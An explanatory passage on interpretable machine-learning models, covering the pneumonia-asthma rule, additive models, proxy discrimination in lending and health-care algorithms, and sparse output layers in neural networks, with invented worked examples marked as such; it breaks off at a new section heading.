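One of the project's methods was software that searches patient records for if-then rules. A typical rule predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. Ambrosino and colleagues ran the software on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 US hospitals to predict which patients would die in hospital.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one of the project's datasets the software learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than others. They say the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that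 lowered their death rate.

The published account of the rule is a recollection by Rich Caruana, who worked on the project. Neither the 1995 paper nor the project's main comparison of methods, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), includes the rule.

### Why the project chose logistic regression

The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, the gap was about 0.02. The team still judged the networks too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

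Caruana and colleagues inferred that the networks had certainly learned that asthma lowers risk, because the rules had. They don't mention testing this directly by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record and seeing whether the network's prediction fell. Their argument didn't need the test, because they knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma column, and were worried about errors nobody had thought of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home without anyone knowing to check for the error.

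The logistic regression had learned the same pattern. Its simplicity only made the error easy to find and change, since the team could replace the negative weight on asthma with a positive one or with zero.

The team may also have given up less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Both figures match those in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which tested models for predicting deaths and severe complications. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how the analysts selected its features. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. In the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

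The asthma example does not support short models in particular. The logistic regression that scored 0.774 used 102 features, and the rule sets in the 1997 study averaged 204 rules. Working through 204 rules by hand for each patient is impractical, but a doctor can read a single rule about asthma and object to it. In Lipton's terms, the models were decomposable but not simulatable, and decomposability was enough to expose the error.

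### An additive model with 56 terms

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, with a newer kind of model. A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve, so that risk can, for example, stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb. Their version, called GA2M, also includes some pairs of features:

$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

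A reader can view each $f_j$ as a graph and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map. The software fits the single-feature curves first. It then ranks all 1,035 pairs of the 46 features by how well they explain the remaining error and keeps the best ten, which gives 56 terms in total. It also shifts every term so that its average over the training patients is zero, so deleting a term leaves the average score unchanged.

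| Model | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

Most of the additive model's gain over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts chose, such as ages 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

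The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with the latter two conditions, too, get earlier and more aggressive care, and would delete or edit the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain if further investigation confirmed this. The 1990s project missed both problems, although it had readable models of the same patients. Doctors probably noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and a rule about chest pain is less obviously wrong.

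### What a heart rate of zero means

Even a feature as plain as heart rate is hard to interpret in this dataset, where it is zero for 91% of the patients. According to the 1997 study by Cooper and colleagues, the database stores a zero both when a value is normal and when it is missing from the medical record, and nobody can tell the two apart. The additive model's graph led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120.

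A single coefficient would have hidden this. Suppose a logistic regression gave heart rate a weight of 0.005 per beat per minute (an invented figure). A reader would conclude that a pulse of 80 instead of 70 adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death, but the training data contain no such comparison because both values are stored as zero. If another hospital used the formula with real measurements, a normal pulse of 75 would add 0.375 to the log-odds, wrongly raising the predicted odds of death by 45%.

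Most patients also have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. The model predicts a lower risk for them, and Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. The feature therefore partly records a doctor's impression of the patient.

Even the names of the columns are uncertain. The 1997 study lists "pleuritic chest pain" and systolic blood pressure, but the 2015 paper, on the same patients, lists "history of chest pain" and diastolic blood pressure. Pleuritic pain is a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause, while a history of chest pain suggests heart disease, so the chest-pain term would have a different explanation in each case. A blood pressure of 50 is also far more alarming if it is systolic than if it is diastolic.

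In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a later set of slides, Caruana advises giving missing values their own code instead of filling them in. That would have helped here only if the people who built the database had distinguished missing values from normal ones.

### Why did fewer asthma patients die?

Intensive care is a plausible explanation, but Caruana and colleagues don't say how many asthma patients received it. An introduction to a later interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal gives a somewhat different explanation, that people with asthma seek help as soon as they notice symptoms and then receive high-quality care.

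A third possibility requires no difference in treatment. The database contains only patients admitted to hospital, and doctors may admit asthma patients with milder pneumonia as a precaution. Suppose that, with or without asthma, half of pneumonia patients have severe cases and half have mild ones, and that 20% of those with severe cases and 2% of those with mild ones die. If doctors admit every asthma patient but only the severe cases among everyone else, 11% of the admitted asthma patients die, compared with 20% of the others. Admission is then a collider, because both asthma and severity influence it. The models can correct for this only to the extent that their other features measure severity.

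The correct weight for asthma depends on why the model learned a negative one. If intensive care saved the asthma patients, they would be in more danger than other patients when treated at home, and the weight should be positive. If doctors admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia, it should be zero. If asthma patients come to hospital earlier in the illness, a negative weight may be partly right even for those treated at home.

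Later medical studies bear on the question without settling it:

- *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* (2022), a national cohort study, found that asthma patients who had pneumonia died at 1.56 times the rate of people without asthma, after adjustment. Asthma patients without pneumonia died at about the same rate as people without asthma. The study shows that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, but it doesn't compare them with other pneumonia patients.
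- *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021) studied severe sepsis, not pneumonia. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 patients without asthma. All of them were critically ill, so access to intensive care can't be the whole explanation for this gap, though doctors might send asthma patients there sooner. Among the 17 patients whose asthma had flared up, 35.3% died.
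- *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia* (2024) found a possible parallel to the lung-disease term in hospital data from Missouri. Among pneumonia patients, 16.5% of those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease died, compared with 18.6% of those without it. An ordinary test of these two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08, and they are not adjusted for age or severity.

### Testing the repair

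Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In his slides, Caruana adds that analysts should keep a doubtful feature in the model during training and edit it afterwards. An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have asthma. Among the patients with asthma, 60% wheeze and 5% die in hospital. Among the others, 10% wheeze and 11% die in hospital. Within each group, wheezing makes no difference to the death rate.

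| Patient | Share who died in hospital | Predicted risk if the analyst sets the asthma weight to zero after training | Predicted risk if the analyst deletes the asthma column before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, wheezing | 5% | 11% | 8.6% |
| Asthma, no wheezing | 5% | 11% | 10.7% |
| No asthma, wheezing | 11% | 11% | 8.6% |
| No asthma, no wheezing | 11% | 11% | 10.7% |

If the analyst deletes the asthma column before training, wheezing becomes a stand-in for asthma and gets a negative weight. The model still underestimates the risk for asthma patients who wheeze, and now also underestimates it for people who wheeze for other reasons. Editing the asthma weight after training avoids this.

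But editing works so well here only because the model assigned the whole effect to asthma. Many fitting methods split an effect among correlated features. With the ridge weights in the earlier two-feature example, deleting the first feature would leave more than 40% of the combined weight.

The pneumonia data contain an even closer overlap. The 1997 study by Cooper and colleagues lists ten diseases, including asthma, and a feature that counts how many of the ten a patient has. Suppose a logistic regression uses all eleven features and gives asthma a weight of −0.5 and the number of diseases a weight of +0.3. A second formula gives asthma −0.2 and the number of diseases zero, and raises the weights of the other nine diseases by 0.3 each. The two formulas make identical predictions for every patient. If an analyst sets the asthma weight to zero in both, the first formula adds 0.3 to the score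 of a patient whose only disease is asthma, and the second adds nothing. The same change therefore produces two different models, and which one the analyst gets depends on how the software happened to divide the weight among the overlapping features.

The additive model has a curve for the number of diseases, so the overlap is less exact there. But the curve gives a lower risk to patients with none of the diseases, so it still includes some of the effect of having asthma. To find how asthma changes the predicted risk, a reader has to add up the asthma term, the step in the disease-count curve and any terms for related features.

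The test data can't show whether a repair is correct. In the wheezing example, the edited model predicts that 11% of asthma patients will die, but only 5% do in the test data, so the repair makes the model look less accurate. An analyst who wants a positive weight instead has to choose its size from medical knowledge, because the database contains no asthma patients treated at home.

### Did the readable model help or mislead?

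Caruana and colleagues use the case to argue for models that people can read. Doctors saw a dangerous rule, understood why it was wrong and kept it from being used on patients. A black-box model with the same flaw might have gone into a clinical trial.

The rule looks like a statement about asthma, and a reader who takes it that way will believe that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues admit that their graphs are so easy to read that people are tempted to interpret them causally. They warn that the graphs would change if someone added or removed features and retrained the model.

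The doctors were not misled because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. That knowledge came from outside the model. For the chest-pain and lung-disease terms they had no such firm expectation, and both went unrecognised for about twenty years. So the case is good evidence that readable terms help experts catch errors that contradict what they know. It is much weaker evidence that readable terms teach experts anything reliable about features they don't already understand. (The apartment-price experiments also suggest that being able to see a formula is not enough.)

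Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is used for. In his slides, Caruana calls the original model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under current treatment. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, he says of such patterns that "they're wrong given what you want to use the model for".

### When a prediction changes the treatment

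If the hospital had sent asthma patients home, and intensive care had been protecting them, more of them would have died than the model predicted. Anyone who checked the results would eventually have noticed. Other errors are harder to detect because treating patients according to the model's prediction makes it come true.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that this can happen even with a single yes-or-no feature. In the paper's simulations, it can happen even when the treatment effect is not extreme and is the same for every patient.

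Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to 200 pneumonia patients, half of them over 80. Thirty of the older patients and 10 of the younger ones die. A model with age group as its only feature predicts risks of 30% and 10%, and its AUC is 0.66. The hospital then decides that patients with a predicted risk above 25% are unlikely to benefit from intensive care and stops offering it to them. Among the next 200 patients, 50 of the older ones die instead of 30, while 10 of the younger ones die, as before. The AUC rises to 0.74, so the model has improved by that measure, although 20 more people have died.

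A closer check would show that 50% of the older patients died, while the model predicted 30%. Updating the model, as many researchers recommend when performance drifts, would make things worse here. In a logistic regression fitted to the new data, the weight on being over 80 rises from 1.35 to 2.20. A reader might think that pneumonia had become more dangerous for old people, when only the hospital's policy had changed.

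The Pittsburgh researchers saw part of this problem early. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They noted that randomly sending patients home to test this would be unethical, and suggested giving a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model's predictions instead. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. A trial like this measures what happens when doctors use a model, so its result doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the coefficients correctly.

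## What does a coefficient mean when the feature is a proxy?

The pneumonia data had no column for how aggressively doctors treated each patient, so asthma may have been a proxy for intensive care. Short formulas leave out most of what influences the outcome they predict, so their features are often proxies for the missing factors.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose an outcome depends on two features,

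$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + e$$

where $e$ is unrelated to both, and the analyst fits a model with $x_1$ only. To see what happens to the coefficient on $x_1$, write the omitted feature in terms of the kept one:

$$x_2 = d_0 + d\,x_1 + v$$

Here $d$ is the slope from regressing $x_2$ on $x_1$, and $v$ is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with $x_1$. Substituting gives

$$y = (b_0 + b_2d_0) + (b_1 + b_2d)\,x_1 + (b_2v + e)$$

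The last bracket is uncorrelated with $x_1$, so the one-feature model gives $x_1$ the coefficient $b_1 + b_2d$, which is its coefficient in the full model plus the omitted feature's coefficient times the slope of the omitted feature on $x_1$. The equation $r_1 = b_1 + \rho\,b_2$ for floor area and rooms is the same formula with standardised features. Collecting more cases doesn't make $b_2d$ smaller.

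Take an invented city, Arden, with two postcodes of equal size. The risk that a borrower defaults depends only on income, and in percentage points it is 26 minus 0.4 for every thousand of annual income. Incomes average 30,000 in the riverside postcode and 45,000 in the hill postcode. A bank that doesn't record income fits a model with one feature, $r$, which is 1 for riverside and 0 for hill. The postcode has no influence of its own, so its coefficient is $0 + (-0.4)\times(-15) = 6$, and the formula is

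$$\text{risk} = 8 + 6r$$

This is right on average for each postcode. But a riverside applicant who earns 45,000 has a true risk of 8% and gets a score of 14%.

In a second invented city, Belford, incomes are the same in both postcodes. Employers discriminate against an ethnic minority, whose members lose their jobs more often and default 16% of the time, compared with 6% for everyone else. The minority makes up 80% of the riverside postcode and 20% of the hill postcode. If the bank leaves ethnicity out, the coefficient on the postcode is $0 + 10 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 6$, and the formula is again $8 + 6r$. A reader who knows what "riverside" means still can't tell from the formula whether the 6 comes from income or ethnicity.

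### Deleting the protected attribute

Lenders commonly leave race and sex out of their models because the law forbids using them. In Belford this reduces the difference between the two groups' average scores from 10 points to 3.6. The remaining difference comes through the postcode, since 80% of the minority and 20% of the others get the 6-point riverside penalty. That penalty misses minority members on the hill and applies to riverside residents outside the minority.

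*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) illustrates the same problem with the example of a bank whose training data contain postcodes but not skin colour. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings", because other data encode membership of the protected group.

Several weak proxies can encode more than one strong one. Suppose the Belford bank has five yes-or-no features like the postcode, each "yes" for 80% of the minority and 20% of the others, and unrelated to one another within each group. A model with all five gives each a coefficient of about 2.5 points, and the gap between the groups' average scores rises to 7.4 points. In general, if the remaining features have no influence of their own, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the variance in group membership that they jointly explain.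 This calculation favours short models, since one proxy brings back 36% of the gap and five bring back 74%. It also shows that small coefficients can add up to a large gap. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender although no single page visit does.

### Pope and Sydnor's correction

A bank could delete the postcode as well, but it would lose whatever legitimate predictive power the postcode has. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) study this problem for variables such as postcodes and credit scores, which correlate with race, gender or age. They propose a method that they say can eliminate proxy effects and still predict better than a model that excludes the correlated variables.

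The omitted-variable formula shows how such a correction can work. The analyst fits the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other coefficients no longer absorb its effect, and then assigns everyone the same value of that attribute when scoring them. Suppose living by the river also adds 2 points to a Belford borrower's risk, whatever their ethnicity, because floods damage shops there. The table compares three formulas, where $g$ is 1 for members of the minority.

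| Formula | Weight on riverside | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| With ethnicity: $5 + 2r + 10g$ | 2 | 11.2 |
| Ethnicity deleted: $7 + 8r$ | 8 | 4.8 |
| Corrected, with $g$ set to 0.5 for everybody: $10 + 2r$ | 2 | 1.2 |

The corrected formula predicts defaults less accurately than $7 + 8r$, but more accurately than a formula that ignores the postcode. Its weight also measures what a reader would expect, the difference in defaults between riverside and hill residents of the same ethnicity.

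Pope and Sydnor illustrate their method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system. According to the Upjohn Institute, the US government has required states since 1993 to identify people likely to stay unemployed for a long time, who must then accept help with their job search or risk losing their benefits. The models used to identify them resemble the bank's formula. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Statistical modeling process* requires officials to estimate each claimant's probability of exhausting their benefits from coefficients on "nondiscriminatory variables", which must include industry or occupation. But many occupations employ mostly men or mostly women. If sex influences how long people stay unemployed and the model omits it, the coefficients on occupation will include part of its effect.

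The correction needs data on the protected attribute, which the analyst may not have or be allowed to use. IZA World of Labor (2021) summarises a report that suggests a similar remedy, including contentious variables in the model at only one stage, but notes that states complying with privacy laws have made it unlawful to include gender, age or ethnicity. The correction also does nothing in Arden if the two ethnic groups earn the same within each postcode. Ethnicity then adds no information about income once the postcode is known, so the weight stays at 6 and a well-paid riverside resident still gets too high a score.

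### Testing a feature for proxy effects

Insurance regulators use the same algebra to look for proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a procedure from Colorado that regresses an outcome, such as approval or the price of a policy, with and without indicators for race and ethnicity, then compares the coefficients on the non-traditional variables. The omitted-variable formula gives the expected change in each coefficient, which is the coefficient on race times the slope of race on that variable, given the others. In the first version of Belford, the weight on the postcode falls from 6 to 0 when the bank adds ethnicity. In Arden the weight doesn't change, so the test distinguishes two cities whose short formulas are identical.

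Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that ignores the outcome and asks only how strongly a feature reveals group membership. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, splits a feature into regions, calculates the group's share of the people in each, and flags the feature if the largest share reaches a threshold:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's share of the whole population, and $B$ is the factor by which the feature's value must multiply the odds of group membership for the test to flag it. If the minority makes up half the population and 80% of the riverside postcode in both Arden and Belford, living there multiplies the odds of belonging to the minority by 4. With $B = 3$, the threshold is 75%, so the test flags the postcode. With $B = 19$, the level Sharma uses in simulations, the threshold is 95% and the postcode passes.

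The test looks at the region of a feature that most reveals group membership, because an average over the whole feature can hide that region. In one simulated feature, group members made up 91% of a single region and 20% of the data overall, but the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02. In the UCI Adult data, a standard test dataset, Sharma found that the value "United-States" for native country had a higher average association with being Asian or Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did, although those three were the values that singled out the group.

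The choice of $B$ matters in real data too. In income data from California, people of "some other race" are 11.7% of the population and at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. The threshold is 28% at $B = 3$, so education counts as a proxy, but at $B = 19$ it would be about 72% and education would pass easily. Sharma lets each organisation set the level, and notes that lenders have agreed to accept credit scores even though they differ between demographic groups.

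Sharma's remedy for a flagged feature makes the feature harder to interpret. A neural network or a set of decision trees calculates a correction from each person's other features and adds it to the flagged one. In one setting, adjusting education this way cut the largest group share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that education added to the model. But the adjusted column no longer records anyone's schooling. If a bank used it in a three-term formula, that term would be as hard to explain as a principal component.

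### Do simple models hurt disadvantaged groups?

These examples start from an already shortened formula. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) ask how the shortening affects a disadvantaged group. In their model, an institution ranks applicants by expected productivity and admits the top ones. Productivity depends on an applicant's features but not on their group. The disadvantaged group has fewer members with the features that matter, and its share of applicants shrinks as productivity rises. A simple model takes applicants who match on some features, ignores their other features, and assigns them all their average productivity. Decision trees and lookup tables with variables deleted both have this form.

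Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple model, there is a more complex one that does at least as well at every admission rate, both on the average productivity of the people it admits and on the disadvantaged group's share of them. At some admission rate, the more complex model is strictly better on both. They also prove that if a simplified model ignores group membership, adding it raises the average productivity of those admitted and lowers the disadvantaged group's share.

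Their worked example is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a firm's applicants do the job well only if they pass a written test and have a good portfolio. Half the applicants are from an advantaged group, in which 90% pass the test and 80% have good portfolios. In the other half, about 10% pass and 20% have good portfolios. The two qualifications are independent within each group, and the firm hires 20% of all applicants.

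| How the firm ranks applicants | Share of hires who do the job well | Disadvantaged share of hires |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 74% | 10% |
| Test only, but disadvantaged applicants with both qualifications go first | 75% | 13% |
| Test and group membership | 80% | 0% |
| Test and portfolio | 100% | 3% |

The second row illustrates the first theorem because it does better than the test on both measures. The third row illustrates the other theorem. When the firm ignores portfolios, group membership becomes a useful proxy for them, and the advantaged group's 80% chance of a good portfolio puts all its successful test-takers ahead. A firm that looked at portfolios would have no reason to use group membership.

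Kleinberg and Mullainathan also construct a case in which group membership predicts success better than a skill that success depends on. Suppose applicants succeed if they have at least two of three skills, and 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the other group have each skill. If a firm hires half the applicants and can use only one feature, 91% of its hires succeed when it chooses by any one skill, and 97% succeed when it chooses by group.

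In a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, racial disparities in callbacks for job applications increased after some US localities stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers then used race as a proxy for criminal record.

The theorems don't show that a short model is always less fair than a longer one. In the table, the firm that reads portfolios hires far better workers than the firm that uses only the test, but fewer of them come from the disadvantaged group, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out about their own example. The rule that beats the test on both counts treats the groups differently, which the law may forbid. They defend allowing this in the analysis by arguing that some group distinctions, such as geographic disadvantage, are legal to use, and that lawmakers should know what is lost under a prohibition.

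The results also depend on the form of disadvantage, and a lower average is not enough for them to hold. In one counterexample, average productivity is 0.182 in the advantaged group and 0.174 in the disadvantaged group, but a simplified model that includes group membership ranks the disadvantaged group higher at each value of the remaining feature.

The paper leaves the question open for short linear formulas. A weighted sum can give every applicant a different score, so it doesn't group people in the way the proofs require. However, the omitted-variable formula gives a linear counterpart of the second theorem. If a linear model drops the portfolio and adds group membership, the coefficient on the group equals the portfolio's weight times the difference in portfolios between members of the two groups with the same test result. This coefficient counts against the disadvantaged group whenever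 its members have worse portfolios at equal test results.

### Health-care cost as a proxy for illness

The outcome a model predicts can also be a proxy. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that identified patients with complex health needs for extra support. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

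The algorithm did what its developers built it to do. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* reports that it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

An invented formula shows why reading the coefficients would not help. Suppose every visit to a doctor costs 500 dollars, and next year's cost is therefore

$$\text{cost} = 500 \times \text{visits this year}$$

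Patients with good access to care make two visits a year for each chronic condition, and patients with poor access make one. The numbers stay the same from year to year. The formula has a single term, its feature has a plain meaning, and its coefficient is exactly right in both groups. If the hospital offers extra support to everyone with a predicted cost of at least 3,000 dollars, patients with good access qualify with three chronic conditions, but patients with poor access need six.

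Colorado's comparison of two regressions would not detect the error either. If a column for group membership is added, its coefficient is zero and the weight on visits stays at 500, because group makes no difference to cost once the number of visits is known. The error comes from using data on cost when the hospital wanted to know who was ill.

Finding this out requires comparing the predictions with a different measure of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* does this with a method called AEquity, using a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to test which of three outcomes was least biased: active chronic conditions, avoidable costs or total costs. The method is limited to outcomes that a hospital has recorded, and a count of diagnosed conditions may also be too low for people who seldom see a doctor.

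*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer's findings concern a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that his team later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The exact percentages may therefore not apply elsewhere. The same problem could affect any model that predicts a convenient record instead of the quantity people care about, such as arrests instead of crimes.

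### Are proxies easier to question in a short list?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan grant that people may find simple models easier to examine for unfairness. When a formula has three terms and one of them is the postcode, a regulator, an applicant or a journalist can object to it. If the postcode is one of 300 inputs to a neural network, it might influence decisions for years without anybody asking about it.

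A linear formula is also easier to investigate because its terms can be examined separately. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) counts part of a model as a proxy if it both influences the output and is associated with the protected attribute, and provides an algorithm that searches for such parts. In one of its datasets, the results suggested that a single input was largely responsible for the proxy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) proposes comparing a model's accuracy on representative test data with and without the suspect variable, and dropping the variable if the accuracy is the same. Testing each of three features this way takes three extra fits.

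This is a good defence of short formulas with named features, but it doesn't help a reader of $1.5A - 0.8B + 0.6C$, who has no names to object to. Even with named features, a reader needs knowledge from outside the formula. To question the riverside postcode, they have to know who lives there, and they can't learn that from the bank's three coefficients. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025) proves a formal version of this point, that no feature counts as a proxy for a protected attribute if the analyst's background knowledge includes nothing about that attribute.

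A reader needs to know more than which correlated group a feature belongs to. Telling Arden from Belford takes data on income and ethnicity within each postcode, and the cost formula looks faultless to anyone who doesn't know that some patients have trouble seeing a doctor. If a reader successfully objects to the postcode, and the bank removes it and runs the lasso again, the lasso may pick another feature from the same correlated group, such as the applicant's school. The reader then has to work out what this more innocent-sounding feature stands for.

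## Does a sparse final layer make a neural network understandable?

Readers may object to a postcode in a lending formula, but they know what it means. The features inside a neural network have no names, because the network learns them during training. Even so, some researchers have put short linear formulas at the end of these networks, hoping to combine the accuracy of learned features with the readability of a sparse model.

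### Refitting the last layer

Most networks that classify images or text have two parts. The feature extractor uses many layers of calculation to turn the input into a list of numbers, the deep features. The output layer is a linear model that scores each class with a weighted sum of the deep features, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 deep features, so its output layer has about two million weights for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

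Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the feature extractor fixed and refitted the output layer. They ran the training photographs through the extractor, standardised the 2,048 output features and fitted a linear classifier with the elastic net, which mixes the lasso and ridge penalties. Gradually lowering the penalty gave them a series of classifiers, from one that used no features to a dense one. They chose the sparsest one with held-out accuracy within 5% of the best. Existing software couldn't handle a problem of this size, so they wrote their own, which fits the whole series for ImageNet in about six hours on one graphics card.

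An accurate layer for ImageNet needed only about 20 deep features per class. In the main comparison, the sparse layer classified 72.24% of test photographs correctly, against 74.03% for the dense one. Classifiers of toxic comments needed fewer than ten features. The loss was larger on a set of photographs of ten kinds of place, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%.

Wong and colleagues also measured how much of each layer's accuracy comes from its ten largest weights per class:

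| ImageNet output layer | All its features | Only the top ten | Everything except the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

Someone who looks only at the dense layer's ten largest weights is therefore studying a much worse classifier than the one in use. The sparse layer's top ten features account for nearly all of its accuracy. The place photographs are again an exception, because the dense layer did as well on them with its top ten features (83.6%) as with all 2,048.

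### What the annotators had to predict

Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand the sparse layer better by recruiting annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task concerned one ImageNet class, which the annotators were not told. They saw the weights of five deep features that the layer used for that class, along with a picture for each feature, generated by software to make that feature as large as possible. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the pictures. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability of the hidden class, regardless of what it showed.

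The study covered 100 classes, with ten tasks per class for each layer and five annotators per task. Annotators chose the right photograph in 63% of tasks with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one; random guessing would give 33%. With the sparse layer, they did better when the right photograph really belonged to the hidden class (72%) than when it didn't (57%).

The pictures came from a different network than the one that scored 72.24%. Pictures generated from an ordinary ResNet-50 are often hard for people to understand, so the researchers used one they had trained on images altered to mislead it. Such training tends to produce features that look more like recognisable things. With its sparse layer, this network classified only 57.65% of photographs correctly and used about 39 features per class. The study therefore doesn't show that people can follow the more accurate model, which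 has shorter formulas.

It also tested a less demanding skill than Lipton's simulatability. The annotators predicted an output from their impression of five pictures, with no feature values to multiply and add, and nobody asked them what any feature meant. Both layers used the same extractor, so the sparse layer did not make any individual feature clearer. Its advantage came from which features it used and how much of the score five of them could cover. Five features out of 39 represent a good part of a class's formula, whereas five from a dense layer may represent very little of it.

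### A fault in a debiased classifier

A sparse layer can still help people find faults in a network. Researchers found that Toxic-BERT, a language network that flags abusive comments, treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of abuse. They trained a second version, Debiased-BERT, to correct this.

Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to both versions and collected the words that most raised or lowered each deep feature. In the first version, words about nationality, religion and sexual identity made up 27% of the words collected for features that signal toxicity. For the dense layer's ten largest features, the share was only 7.5%, so the bias was much harder to see there. In the debiased version, such words had largely moved to features that count as evidence against toxicity, where they made up 43% of the words.

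If the network works this way, adding such a word to an abusive comment should help it pass. The researchers appended "christianity" to comments that the sparse version had correctly flagged, and 74.4% of them then passed. With the original, dense-layer Debiased-BERT, 62.2% of the same comments passed. The sparse layer had led the researchers to a fault in the network that people actually use, and the test of that fault didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature. The size of the effect is less certain. The three published examples started at scores of 0.51 or 0.52, just above the cut-off of 0.5, so a small change in score was enough to make them pass. Appending a neutral word as a control would show how much of the effect is due to religion.

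Mistakes on photographs were also easier to trace. For more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's errors, setting a single deep feature to zero removed the error. For the network trained on altered images, annotators thought the picture of the responsible feature matched the misclassified photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

### Only the last step got shorter

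ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters. Limiting the output layer to 20 features for each of 1,000 classes cuts its weights from two million to about 20,000, but leaves the 23.5 million parameters in the feature extractor unchanged. Computing the deep features of one photograph still takes about four billion multiplications.

Suppose the score for the class "quill" began like this (the numbers are invented):

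$$z_{\text{quill}} = 0.9\,f_{317} + 0.6\,f_{1204} + 0.4\,f_{58} + \dots$$

Anyone given the feature values can add up these terms, but nobody can compute $f_{317}$ from the photograph by hand or tell from the formula what it responds to. It resembles ExternalRiskEstimate in the credit data, except that nobody has years of experience with $f_{317}$. The pictures that Wong and colleagues generated for the real "quill" class suggest that its features respond to a feathery texture and a glass bottle in the background. If that is right, one of the terms is a proxy, since a bottle of ink is not part of a quill.

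The last step also takes more than one formula, because the model predicts whichever of the 1,000 classes has the highest score. Computing all the scores by hand takes about 20,000 multiplications, which at ten seconds each is more than two days without a break. Comparing two classes, such as "quill" and "fountain pen", is manageable.

Wong and colleagues describe their method as a tool for debugging and say they are not directly aiming for a complete account of how the network decides.

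### Classifiers with five features per class

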